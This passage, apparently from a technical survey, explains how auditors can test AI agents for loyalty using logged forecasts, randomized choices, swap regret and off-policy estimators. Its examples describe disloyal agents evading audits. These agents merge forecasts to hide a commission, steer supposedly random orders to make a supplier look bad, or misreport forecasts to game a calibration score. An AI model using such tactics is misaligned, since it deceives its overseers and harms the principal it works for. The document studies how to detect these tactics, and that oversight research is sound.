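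An auditor can also use what it already knows about the process. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) first shows how easily an ignorant forecaster can pass a test that assumes nothing about the process. The forecaster passes if it gave the observed events a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Over ten days of rain or no rain, there are 1,024 possible records. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, give it zero probability, and give every other record a higher probability than the benchmark does. It then fails only if the record it picked occurs, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing.

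This trick becomes harder if the auditor accepts only forecasts that fit a known family of processes. Pomatto proves that a test can then resist manipulation exactly when some weighted average of the family's predictions is far from the predictions of every member. The best test compares the forecaster with an observer who starts from such an average. This approach may well suit port congestion, since an auditor probably knows something about its seasons and typical length. It suits a new market less well, because a wrong assumption could lead the auditor to fail an honest agent.

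An auditor could also ask for more than daily forecasts. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The forecaster must supply a complete theory, including forecasts for sequences of events that never happen. A log doesn't contain these forecasts, but an auditor who can run a copy of the agent's forecasting program could collect them. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that tests of this type can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

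Limits on computing power may also help expose ignorant forecasters. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presents a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard computational problems, such as factoring large numbers. The test relies on sequences that encode numbers and their factors, so it proves that faking can be computationally hard but offers little direct help with shipping records.

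### Measuring forecasts by the decisions they support

Full calibration is slow to achieve, and decisions often don't require it. The shipping agent only has to know whether the chance of a clear port is above or below 60%. Roth and Shi (2024) use this in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* to design forecasts for many users whose payoffs differ and are unknown to the forecaster.

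When the forecast is a single probability, any user's payoffs divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, with one best option in each. Roth and Shi therefore make forecasts that are right on average within every possible interval, though not necessarily at every stated probability, and everyone who acts on them has low swap regret. After a million decisions, regret is about 0.001 with this method and about 0.01 with standard calibration, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap widens when the agent must forecast several quantities at once. With ten quantities, the standard guarantee after a million decisions limits regret only to about 0.5. Roth and Shi can keep it near 0.01, again ignoring constants, if users respond smoothly to small changes in the forecast, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

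They also show why forecasts that suit one user may fail another with almost the same payoffs. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster gives 49% before each one that happens and 51% before each one that doesn't. A user who acts at 49% or above always acts and has no swap regret. A user who acts only at 50% or above is wrong every time and has a swap regret of 1, the maximum, although the two users' payoffs differ by less than 0.02. An auditor that checks forecasts only against its own estimate of the principal's payoffs could miss such a failure.

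*U-calibration*, which Bobby Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, guarantees every user low external regret. This is easier to achieve, but it allows the offsetting that let the corrupt purchasing agent pass. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu's stricter *calibration decision loss* measures the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain from correcting the forecasts to match the observed frequencies.

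Some agents use their forecasts cautiously because they don't fully trust them. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a decision-maker who knows only that the forecasts are right on average across the cases where they make a given option look best. Taking these forecasts at face value gives the best worst-case result of any way of using them. An agent with such forecasts therefore can't defend a harmful choice merely by saying that it allowed for errors in them.

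Scoring an agent's calibration may also give it a reason to misreport. If events it gave a 70% chance have happened only 60% of the time, it can improve its record by giving 70% to an event it knows is certain. Researchers call a measure *truthful* if honest forecasts give the best expected score, and many standard measures are not. In 2025 Mingda Qiao and Eric Zhao proposed a measure that protects people who act on the forecasts and is approximately truthful under some conditions, but they also proved that no measure of this kind can be fully satisfactory in every setting.

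### What an auditor gains from logged forecasts

If the log contains forecasts, an auditor can test more detailed replacements, such as choosing sea whenever the agent forecast 70% and chose air. The table compares this test with ordinary swap regret for four versions of the shipping agent. The agent with the 2-point commission values air at 8, so it chooses sea only when its forecast is above 80%.

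| Agent | Company earns | Swap regret per shipment | Regret using forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-point commission | 720 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5-point commission | 600 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Always forecasts 63% | 630 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the small commission passes the ordinary test. It sent 60 shipments by air, and the port was clear for 27 of them, so moving them all to sea would have lost money. But for the 30 shipments where the agent forecast a 70% chance of a clear port, sea would have earned 30 points more. The forecasts show that the agent could tell these shipments apart from the others.

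Forecasts also help the auditor find the source of a loss. The fault lies in the agent's choice if it correctly forecasts a clear port and still chooses air freight, and in its forecast if it chooses air freight because it wrongly expects congestion. This helps the auditor distinguish a lack of competence from a wrong aim, though an agent with the right aim can still make a mistake in comparing payoffs.

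A disloyal agent that expects the audit can merge its 70% and 20% forecasts into a single forecast of 45%, which is calibrated because the port was clear for 27 of the 60 shipments they covered. Air is the best response to 45%, so the agent passes every test in the table and keeps its commission.

Cross-calibration can catch this if the auditor has another source of forecasts, such as a public port bulletin. In the 30 shipments where the bulletin gives 70% and the agent gives 45%, the port was clear 70% of the time, so the agent fails the test. The bulletin doesn't have to be better than the agent overall, but it must distinguish some of the cases to which the agent gave the same forecast.

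The agent should record each forecast before it chooses, and the forecast should be about something the auditor can check whatever the agent chooses, such as the state of the port. If the agent instead forecasts that a particular carrier will deliver on time, the auditor can check the forecast against the log only if that carrier received the shipment.

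## How is regret worked out when the log shows only the options taken?

Swap regret depends on the payoffs of options the agent didn't take, which a log doesn't record. An auditor can estimate these payoffs if the agent makes some choices at random and records the odds. From here on, we assume the auditor knows the assigned objective and can score any recorded outcome against it.

### What the log must hold

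For each decision, Hartline and colleagues require the option the agent took, the outcome, and the probability the agent gave to every option just before it chose.

The logged probabilities must be the ones the agent actually used. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li (2026) studies logs of AI agents choosing between software tools and warns against recording a language model's confidence instead. If a model is 80% confident in one tool but always picks the tool it is most confident in, it chooses that tool with probability 100%. In most of Li's simulations, a simple program took the cheapest permitted tool 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random from all permitted options, including doing nothing, so the exact probabilities could be calculated from the program's rule.

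The auditor must also be able to trust that the agent chose at random. Suppose an agent claims to send a random 20% of orders to supplier B and the rest to supplier C. C always earns the company 6 points. B doesn't stock every item, so it earns 9 on four-fifths of orders and 4 on the rest, an average of 8. If the choice were random, the log would show an average of about 8 for B. But an agent that favours C could send B exactly the orders that B handles badly. The log would then show B earning 4 every time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that C was the better supplier.

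The cryptography that Hartline and colleagues suggest could rule this out. For example, the agent could give the auditor its probabilities before each choice, then pick an option using a random number that neither of them controls. Li's logs use a weaker safeguard: each record carries a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. But Li notes that a hash can't prove the record was true when the agent wrote it.

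### Estimating a payoff the agent never saw

The standard method is the *propensity score estimator*. It divides the payoff of the option taken by the probability of taking it, and enters zero for every other option. If $\pi_t(b)$ is the probability of option $b$ in decision $t$, and $a_t$ is the option taken, the estimated payoff is

$$\hat u_t(b)=\begin{cases}u_t(b)/\pi_t(b) & \text{if } b=a_t\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

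An order that had a 20% chance of going to B and went there represents five similar orders, so its payoff counts five times.

The estimate for a single decision is usually far off, but it is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. The proof, which Hartline sets out, takes two lines. The estimate equals $u_t(b)/\pi_t(b)$ with probability $\pi_t(b)$, and zero the rest of the time, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u_t(b)]=\pi_t(b)\cdot\frac{u_t(b)}{\pi_t(b)}+\bigl(1-\pi_t(b)\bigr)\cdot 0=u_t(b)$$

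If B would earn 8 on an order and has a 20% chance of being chosen for it, the estimate is 40 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages 8. The agent may change its probabilities between decisions as it learns, as long as it fixes them before each draw. Every option must have a nonzero probability, because the formula divides by it.

### Five orders by hand

Suppose B would earn 8 on every order and C would earn 6. The auditor doesn't know this and has only the first four columns of the following table. The last two columns give the estimates.

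| Order | Chance of B / C | Supplier taken | Payoff | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 80% | C | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20% / 80% | C | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 20% / 80% | B | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% / 50% | C | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 50% / 50% | B | 8 | 16 | 0 |

With probabilities in the log, the auditor can weight each replacement by how likely the agent was to choose the option in question, rather than by whether it happened to do so. The estimated gain from replacing $a$ with $b$ is

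$$\hat G(a\to b)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a)\bigl[\hat u_t(b)-\hat u_t(a)\bigr]$$

As with a complete record of payoffs, the auditor finds the best substitute for each option separately and adds up the gains:

$$\hat R_{\text{swap}}=\sum_{a}\max_{b}\hat G(a\to b)$$

Replacing C with B gives contributions of −6, −6, +32, −6 and +8 from the five orders, which add up to 22, or 4.4 per order. Replacing B with C gives +1.5, +1.5, −8, +6 and −8, or −1.4 per order, so the auditor does not replace B, and the estimated swap regret is 4.4 per order.

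The true figure is 1.36, because the agent chose C with an average probability of 68% and B would have earned 2 points more each time. Five decisions are far too few for a reliable estimate. If order 3 had happened to go to C instead, the estimate would have been 0.5, and it would have come from replacing B with C, even though B earns more.

Taking the best replacement for each option also pushes the regret estimate upwards. The estimated gain from any one replacement is right on average, but the replacement with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high by chance, so even an agent with no regret will often appear to have some.

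An auditor can reduce the noise by predicting each payoff and using the log only to correct the predictions. Suppose the auditor uses the suppliers' price lists to predict 7 points for B and 6 for C. For the option taken, the auditor then subtracts the prediction from the actual payoff, divides the difference by the probability of taking that option, and adds the result to the prediction. B's estimate for order 3 becomes 7 + 1/0.2 = 12 instead of 40, and estimated regret falls from 4.4 to 1.68.

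This *doubly robust* estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor, provided that the prediction of an order's payoffs doesn't use that order's outcome. It had a smaller average error than the plain propensity score in all nine settings that Li first simulated. For instance, when the agent explored little, its average error was 0.033, compared with 0.073 for the propensity score, on a scale where a successful task is worth 1 point before costs.

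### Options the agent never tried

The commission-taking agent from the first example sent ordinary orders to C every time. Because B had no chance of getting them, the propensity score estimator puts B's payoff at zero, and C's 6 points look excellent by comparison. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes this bias as arising whenever the auditor evaluates choices that include an option with a non-zero expected payoff but no chance of appearing in the log.

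An agent may never try an option it is permitted to use. In one set of Li's simulations, the logging program never picked three of the eleven tools, although agents were allowed to use them. In all five runs, Li could not determine from the logs how well two of the competing strategies would have performed, because those strategies relied on the missing tools. Li's evaluation program reports such values as unknown rather than dropping the cases or filling them in with a model's predictions.

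*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that regret cannot, in general, be calculated from a log that shows only the options taken. The proof uses two markets that produce the same log. Suppose a seller with no costs can charge 1, 2 or 3. It always charges 2, and half of all buyers buy.

- If nobody would pay 3, the seller earns 1 per buyer at a price of 2 and could not have done better. Its swap regret is zero.
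- If half of all buyers would also pay 3, the seller could have earned 1.5 per buyer. Its swap regret is 0.5.

In both markets the log shows a price of 2 and sales to half the buyers. Any fixed calculation therefore gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one, and a longer log doesn't help. A seller whose buyers would refuse to pay 3 has done nothing wrong but can't prove it from the log.

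### Pessimistic regret

Some error is unavoidable, so an auditor has to decide whether to risk underestimating or overestimating regret. The 2025 paper requires that, as the log grows, the chance of underestimating the true regret by more than any fixed amount shrink to zero. It allows overestimates, on the view that a seller is responsible for showing that it competes.

*Pessimistic regret* is the highest swap regret consistent with the log. In the example it is 0.5, whichever market the seller is in.

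An audit that meets the paper's requirement has to report at least the pessimistic regret. Suppose an audit reported 0.2 for the seller in the example. If half of all buyers would pay 3, that figure is too low by 0.3. The auditor can't rule this out, because the log and the report would look the same either way. The same argument applies to any log with gaps. Some set of payoffs fits the log and produces the pessimistic regret, so an audit that reports less would clear a bad run if those were the true payoffs.

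High pessimistic regret can therefore mean that an agent chose badly or that it left too little evidence. To tell which, an auditor can also calculate the lowest regret compatible with the log by assuming that untried options would have earned as little as possible. If this figure is also high, the agent chose badly.

Both figures describe a single run of decisions, and the same program might have behaved differently in another. Suppose an agent secretly tosses a coin before its first order to decide whether to work for its principal or for supplier C. The log contains only the behaviour that the coin selected, so an agent whose toss favoured the principal would pass the test. The paper proves that no method can reliably estimate the program's average regret over both outcomes from such a log, even if every option had some chance of being chosen in every decision.

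### The audit and its pass rule

The paper's audit of a seller has four steps.

1. Estimate sales at every price in every round. If a price had some chance of selection, use the propensity score. If it had none, use the estimate for the nearest lower price that had some chance. If there is no such price, assume that every buyer would have bought.
2. Calculate the gain from each replacement, take the best one for each price, and add up the gains.
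3. If the seller's cost is unknown, repeat this for every plausible cost and keep the lowest result. A principal that set the assigned objective itself can skip this step.
4. Add a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regulator's target for regret.

The second rule in step 1 works because raising a price never increases sales. Sales at 3 can't exceed sales at 2, so the estimate for 2 is a safe upper limit on sales at 3. The limit is very tight when the seller has used a price just below the untried one. For example, a seller that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 adds at most one cent per sale to its pessimistic regret this way.

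The original 2024 audit required every price to have some chance of being chosen in every round, so a competitive seller that avoided round-number prices, or the number 13, could not pass without changing its algorithm.

The margin for error in step 4 is

$$\delta=\frac{k\,h}{T}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{m_t}+1\right)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of options, $h$ the highest price (or, for other decisions, the highest possible payoff), $\alpha$ the chance of error the auditor accepts, and $m_t$ the smallest probability in decision $t$ among options that had some chance. For the five orders worked out above, with payoffs of up to 10 and a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 143 points per order. No agent could pass on such a log, however good its decisions were. The margin shrinks as the log gets longer and as the agent gives its rarer options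 a larger chance.

This rule protects the public even when the log is short. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because the margin makes up for any likely underestimate. A good seller needs enough data to be sure of passing. If its pessimistic regret is at most $r$ and the margin has fallen to $r/2$, the estimate will probably be at most $1.5r$. Adding the margin gives at most $2r$, so the seller passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose pessimistic regret is between $r$ and $2r$ may pass or fail.

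The paper also proves that, as the log grows, any amount by which the estimate in step 2 exceeds pessimistic regret shrinks toward zero. So in the long run, no audit that reliably fails bad runs can be more lenient than this one.

The target $r$ can't be zero, because the margin never disappears completely and honest agents have some real regret. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions with competitive bidders whose bids included random noise. These bidders had positive swap regret even after a correction for the upward bias that comes from picking the best replacement. A regulator would have to set its target above their regret to avoid failing them.

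### Options with no natural order

Sales fall as prices rise, but no similar rule links one supplier, flight or job applicant to the next. Without such a rule, the only safe assumption is that an untried option would have brought the highest possible payoff, which is 10 points per order in the first purchasing example.

The table applies this assumption to three agents facing the 50 urgent and 50 ordinary orders from that example. None of them chooses at random.

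| Agent | Average payoff | True swap regret | Pessimistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends urgent orders to A, ordinary to B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends urgent orders to A, ordinary to C | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends everything to B | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Pessimistic regret here is 10 minus the average payoff. With no randomness in the log, the audit only checks whether the average payoff is close to the highest imaginable one. It can't distinguish a disloyal agent from a loyal one whose suppliers are worse. If the best payoff available from any supplier averaged 8 points, a perfectly loyal agent would have the same pessimistic regret as the commission-taker in the second row.

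The assumption matters less when the gaps are small. In Li's formula, the uncertainty in comparing two ways of choosing is the range of possible payoffs times the share of decisions in which only one of the two would pick a given untried option, summed over all such options. Replacing C with an untried B on half of all orders leaves a range of 10 × 0.5 = 5 points per order, from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2. If B were untried on only 2% of orders, these gaps would leave a range of 0.2 points.

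*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) takes a similar approach to measuring treatment effects, using an ordinary estimate for people who could have received either treatment and worst-case limits for everyone else. The result is informative when the second group is small compared with the effect measured in the first. A purchasing agent could therefore keep a few critical orders out of the random draw and still have a useful log.

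An auditor that knows more about the options can assume less than the worst. *DOLCE* (2025), which traces worst-case limits of this kind to work published by Charles Manski in 1990, notes that further assumptions can narrow them. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to proceed:

- Assume that similar options have similar payoffs. This might suit flights that leave an hour apart.
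- Extrapolate the payoffs of untried options from those of options in the log.
- Compare the agent only with options, or ways of choosing, that the log covers.

An audit built on such an assumption can clear a bad run if the assumption is false. Leaving out untried options is especially risky in a test of loyalty, because it would remove B from the comparison for ordinary orders, and B is the supplier the commission-taker had most reason to avoid. Limits are safer when they come from evidence the agent doesn't control, such as B's published prices. If those prices showed that B could earn no more than 8.5 points on an ordinary order, the auditor could use 8.5 for B instead of 10. The auditor would need a similar limit for A before the commission-taker's pessimistic regret came down.

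### Logs without probabilities

Many logs record choices and outcomes but not the probability of the agent choosing each option. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that an auditor can still approximate these probabilities if they change slowly. To estimate them for decision 50,000, for example, the auditor counts how often the agent took each option in a window of decisions around it. A longer window reduces the effect of luck but includes more decisions made when the probabilities were different.

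Suppose no option's probability changes by more than $\varepsilon$ from one decision to the next. With the best choice of window, the estimated probabilities for all $T$ decisions and $k$ options are, with probability at least $1-\beta$, within

$$\left(4\,\varepsilon\ln\frac{2Tk}{\beta}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true ones. For a million decisions, five options, a 5% chance of error and changes of at most one in a million per decision, the estimates are within about 4 percentage points. The window is about 21,000 decisions long.

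An error of 4 percentage points matters little for an option with a 50% chance, but it could turn a 5% chance into 1% and make the payoff estimate five times too large. The paper therefore requires every option that the agent uses at all to have a probability well above the likely error, and adds a further margin before the agent can pass.

Some learning algorithms change slowly enough by design. Multiplicative weights, a common method that raises an option's weight in small steps when that option does well, never changes a probability by more than its step size. But the paper leaves open how an auditor could confirm from the log alone that an unfamiliar agent changes this slowly.

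This matters most when the agent has side information. If the commission-taker's urgent and ordinary orders arrived in a mixed sequence, a window would show A and C each getting about half of them, as if the agent chose at random. An auditor who assumed a 50% chance for each would estimate that A earns 10 points on a typical order and C earns 6, so moving C's orders to A would gain 2 points per order. The move would actually lose 2.5 points per order, because A is a poor choice for ordinary orders. The true probability of choosing A jumped between 0 and 100% from one order to the next, and the auditor could have seen this only in a record of the probabilities.

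## How many logged decisions does a reliable test need?

On the five-order log, the margin for error came to about 143 points per order. An honest agent can count on passing only when the margin has shrunk to half the target $r$, and the time this takes depends heavily on how often the agent tries each option. According to Hartline and colleagues, a log is long enough when the number of decisions reaches

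$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{kh}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{q}+1\right)^2$$

As before, $k$ is the number of options, $h$ the highest possible payoff, $r$ the target for regret and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. The exploration probability $q$ is the smallest probability the agent gives any option in any decision. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* keeps the formula but excludes options with zero probability from $q$, because pessimistic regret already covers them.

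For an agent with ten options, payoffs between 0 and 1, a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the first factor is about 16.6 and the second is 40,000.

| Exploration probability | Share of decisions left to chance | Decisions by the formula | Decisions for a margin of $r/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80 million | 321 million |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.8 billion | 27 billion |
| 0.001 | 1% | 665 billion | 2.7 trillion |

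The agent in the first row picks at random every time, so by this formula a test of any agent with ten options needs at least 80 million logged decisions.

The last column is there because the formula seems to give a number of decisions that is too small by a factor of four. At the stated $T$, the margin equals $r$, so an agent with regret of exactly $r$ passes only if its estimate doesn't come out too high, which gives it about an even chance. The proof in the 2025 paper takes the margin to be at most $r/2$, which requires four times as many decisions. An appendix to the 2024 paper restates the theorem with the larger number, but the proof below it starts from the smaller one. The smaller number is still enough for an agent with no regret, and the guarantee against bad agents doesn't depend on the length of the log, so the mistake affects only honest agents with some regret. A program making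 a thousand decisions a second would need about ten months to log 27 billion.

### Adding random choices to an existing agent

Most agents never pick some of their options, but an operator can make them try every option occasionally. Hartline and colleagues describe a wrapper for any existing program. Before each decision, the wrapper picks an option uniformly at random with probability $kq$, and otherwise lets the program choose. With ten options and $q = 0.01$, the wrapper makes 10% of the decisions. If the program's own choice is deterministic, the log shows a 91% probability for that choice and 1% for each of the other options.

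The program must cope with the decisions it misses. Hartline and colleagues call a program *blackout robust* if its regret stays as low when it handles only a random selection of the decisions. They show that any program whose regret shrinks towards zero is blackout robust if conditions are statistically the same in every decision, or if the program's guarantee covers any sequence of events. In other settings, a program can fail to be blackout robust. For example, a purchasing agent that follows a weekly cycle by counting its own orders would lose track of the cycle whenever the wrapper placed an order. Language-model agents generally come with no regret guarantee, so their operators would have to check blackout robustness by experiment.

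Random choices also reduce the principal's payoff. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the wrapper can add up to $kq$ to regret. At $q = 0.01$ this is 0.1 per decision, twice the target, so the wrapper alone could make a faultless program fail. This worst case occurs when nearly every random pick forfeits the whole payoff. If a random option is 0.2 worse on average, the wrapper adds only 0.02.

An operator has to set $q$ at 0.0025 to guarantee that exploring will use no more than half the target, and the log then needs about 427 billion decisions. Under a rule like this, $q$ has to fall with the target, so halving the target multiplies the required log by about sixteen. Doubling the number of options also multiplies it by about sixteen.

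The auditor can partly avoid this problem if the log marks the wrapper's picks. The auditor can then compute regret from the program's own probabilities and leave the loss from exploring out of the verdict. The principal still bears that loss, but it no longer makes the agent fail the test.

### A million rounds in simulation

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* tests its audit on two simulated sellers, each with 19 possible prices, across a million rounds. The sellers explore 1% of the time, and dividing that 1% among the 19 prices gives a $q$ of about 0.0005.

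The paper estimates one seller's regret at about 0.003 under one assumption about its costs and 0.012 under another, and compares both with an example threshold of 0.006. The paper's formula gives a margin for error of about 150 at a 5% chance of error, although no seller can earn more than 0.95 in a round. The reported estimates must therefore leave out the margin, since every seller would fail the test if it were added. If 0.006 is the target, the margin would have to fall to 0.003, which would take about 2.5 quadrillion rounds.

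Even without the margin, a million rounds is rather few. Each price the seller doesn't favour comes up about 526 times, and chance typically shifts this count by about 4%. The propensity score multiplies each appearance by 1,900 whatever the count, so the error carries over to the estimated profit. The market mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, where the first seller could have earned about 0.18 a round by charging 0.50. An error of about 4% in that figure is nearly 0.008, which is more than the threshold. Averaging over the simulation's 100 runs would make the estimate ten times as precise, but a regulator would have only one run.

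### Why the formula gives such large numbers

The number of decisions given by the formula is enough for a reliable test, but a better analysis might show that far fewer would do. Two steps in the proof increase the number.

The proof relies on Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a total can drift when each step has a known maximum size. For an option with a 1% chance, a single estimate can be too high by about 100. The inequality allows for an error of that size in every decision, even though the estimate jumps that high in only one decision in a hundred.

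The proof also divides the permitted error equally among the $k$ options and requires each to stay within its share. This multiplies the required number of logged decisions by $k^2$, or 100 in the example, even though ten separate errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction.

Freedman's inequality, a standard alternative, accounts for how rare the large jumps are. The middle column below shows the number of logged decisions needed when it is applied to all ten billion replacement rules at once, with a known objective and a margin of $r/2$. The last column is a rough minimum, the number needed to estimate the average payoff of one rarely chosen option to within 0.05.

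| Exploration probability | Decisions by Freedman's inequality | Decisions to measure one option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 780,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 million | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 86 million | 400,000 |

The numbers in the middle column are 400 to 30,000 times smaller than those from the corrected formula, with the same guarantees. An auditor could use them today by changing the margin in the pass rule.

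An option with a 1% chance of being chosen comes up about 400 times in 40,000 decisions, and the average of 400 yes-or-no results is within 0.05 of the truth about 95% of the time. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. Off-policy evaluation uses decisions made in one way to estimate how well another way would have done. For a single option in a long log, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is proportional to $1/(qT)$, where $q$ is the option's chance of being chosen and $T$ is the number of logged decisions.

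The minimum number is much higher for chains of decisions where only the final result counts. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs a case in which the logged choices depend on earlier events in the chain and every option has at least a one-in-six chance of being chosen. The auditor only has to tell whether another way of acting would earn 1/4 or 3/4. Doing this with a 5% chance of error takes at least 371 logged chains if each has ten steps, and about 4 billion if each has fifty. The case is artificial, but an agent that books a trip in fifty dependent steps is much harder to audit than one that places fifty separate orders.

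### Getting more from the same log

The most obvious improvement is the doubly robust estimate, which predicts each payoff and uses the log to correct the prediction. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes it as a default choice in many studies. If the auditor can be sure that the predictions are within 0.1 of the true payoffs, the test needs about 90,000 decisions instead of the 8.5 million in the table, because only the prediction errors are multiplied by 100.

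All of this gain comes from what the auditor already knows about payoffs. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proves a lower limit on the error when the auditor has no reliable model of payoffs, and shows that plain propensity scores and doubly robust estimates both reach it, up to a constant factor. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) likewise notes that propensity weighting is the best possible method in the worst case when situations vary widely and nothing is known about payoffs. Information about payoffs, such as price lists and delivery records, may therefore help an auditor more than a better formula.

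Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions. In the simulated market, this would remove the 4% error, which came entirely from how often a price happened to come up. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) uses this idea to build confidence intervals. It also discusses the common practice of capping large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it, and nobody has a good way to choose the cap.

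Ma and colleagues recommend a "Switch" estimator, which uses a simple average of recorded payoffs for options the agent chose too rarely and propensity scores for the rest. Its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible for logs of any length. But, like propensity scoring, it estimates a payoff of zero for any option the agent never chose, so a test that uses it could overlook a supplier that a disloyal agent avoids.

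Ma and colleagues also show that without the probabilities, the squared error in evaluating a rule that spreads its choices over ten options can be about ten times larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error does not increase in this way for a rule that always picks the same option.

The operator can also learn more from each random choice by favoring options that look promising. One simulation in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* evaluated a recommender that used only the best ten of 10,000 items. A thousand observations concentrated on ten items that looked promising were as informative as 100,000 spread evenly. The principal also loses less when the random choices favor good options. The principal or the auditor should decide which options look promising, because an agent that supplies those estimates can rate supplier B poorly and keep B out of the draw. The paper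 finds that spreading choices evenly gives the best worst-case error when nobody knows anything about payoffs or about which alternatives they will want to evaluate.

The formula also assumes that the auditor fixes the length of the log in advance and tests once. Someone who repeated a test every month, with a 5% chance of error each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one error in a year if the months were independent. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether an audit could run continuously. One way to do this is with a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges, updated as the log grows, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. The auditor can check it at any time and stop once the answer is clear. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs these sequences for logged decisions, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) tightens them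 with doubly robust estimates and allows for agents that change their behaviour as they learn. Both methods evaluate a given way of choosing, so an auditor would have to run one sequence for each possible swap and divide the chance of error among them. This adds little to the required length of the log, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps.

*PERRY* (2025) combines real records with synthetic ones to produce confidence intervals. This could suit a principal with a short log and a good simulator, though few purchasing departments have such a simulator.

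### When the log shows what every option would have paid

All these numbers result from having to estimate the payoffs of options the agent didn't take. If the log records every option's payoff, the required number of decisions no longer depends on $q$, and the agent doesn't have to explore.

Suppose the firm that books ten thousand flights through one agent compares two airlines and picks between them at random for 10% of bookings. By the Freedman calculation, the lowest target it could set is about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too lax to be useful. But if the agent saves both fares for each booking, the auditor can calculate the regret on price exactly, whether there are ten thousand bookings or fifty. The auditor would then need estimates only for matters such as delays. Saving the offers takes little effort, and a principal should probably insist on it before considering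 random bookings.

Forecasts of events that everyone can observe, such as port congestion, have a similar advantage, but some uncertainty remains about how good future forecasts will be. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that for any calibration score that limits swap regret for every user, the sampling error over $T$ forecasts can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their score nearly reaches this rate, while the best earlier ones had an error that shrank as $1/T^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 forecasts with the new score and a million with the older ones.

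Bairaktari and colleagues also point out that if a forecaster never gives exactly the same probability twice, an auditor can replace each forecast with what actually happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then appears to have high regret, however long the log. The solution is to round the forecasts, say to the nearest 5%, and to have the agent act on the rounded figures.

### Which decisions suit the test

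*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes its bound as large and recommends the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. Advertising bids and online prices fit best, because an agent may make millions of them a day, the result arrives within minutes, and one bad random choice costs almost nothing. Routing calls or network traffic is similar. So is recommending songs or articles, if the auditor groups the thousands of items into a manageable number of options.

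The test doesn't suit decisions such as a company's choice of head office, yearly insurance contract or next finance director. There are too few of them to give a useful average, and a random choice could be ruinous, so someone has to examine them one at a time.

Even an agent that makes decisions often shouldn't randomize them if random choices would harm people. Ma and colleagues cite clinical trials and autonomous driving as settings where trying out a policy can be dangerous or unethical. An agent that screens job applicants might make a hundred thousand decisions a year, but rejecting one good candidate in a hundred at random would be unfair to that person and hard to defend in court. Deliberate randomness is acceptable only if the losses are small and reversible and fall on a principal who has agreed to them.

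In some of these cases, other people's choices can supply the variation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail badly when a system always ranks items the same way, and instead uses the unpredictability of users' clicks. An agent that gives a manager a shortlist of five candidates could leave a similar record of the manager's choices. This record would help an auditor judge the order of the list but would contain nothing about the candidates the agent left off.

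## Which objectives could explain a given log?

An auditor who knows the assigned objective can calculate the agent's regret from a log, and one who doesn't can instead work out which objectives would make that regret low. Nekipelov and colleagues developed this method for search advertising, where the search engine receives every bid but only the advertiser knows what a click is worth.

### One inequality for each alternative

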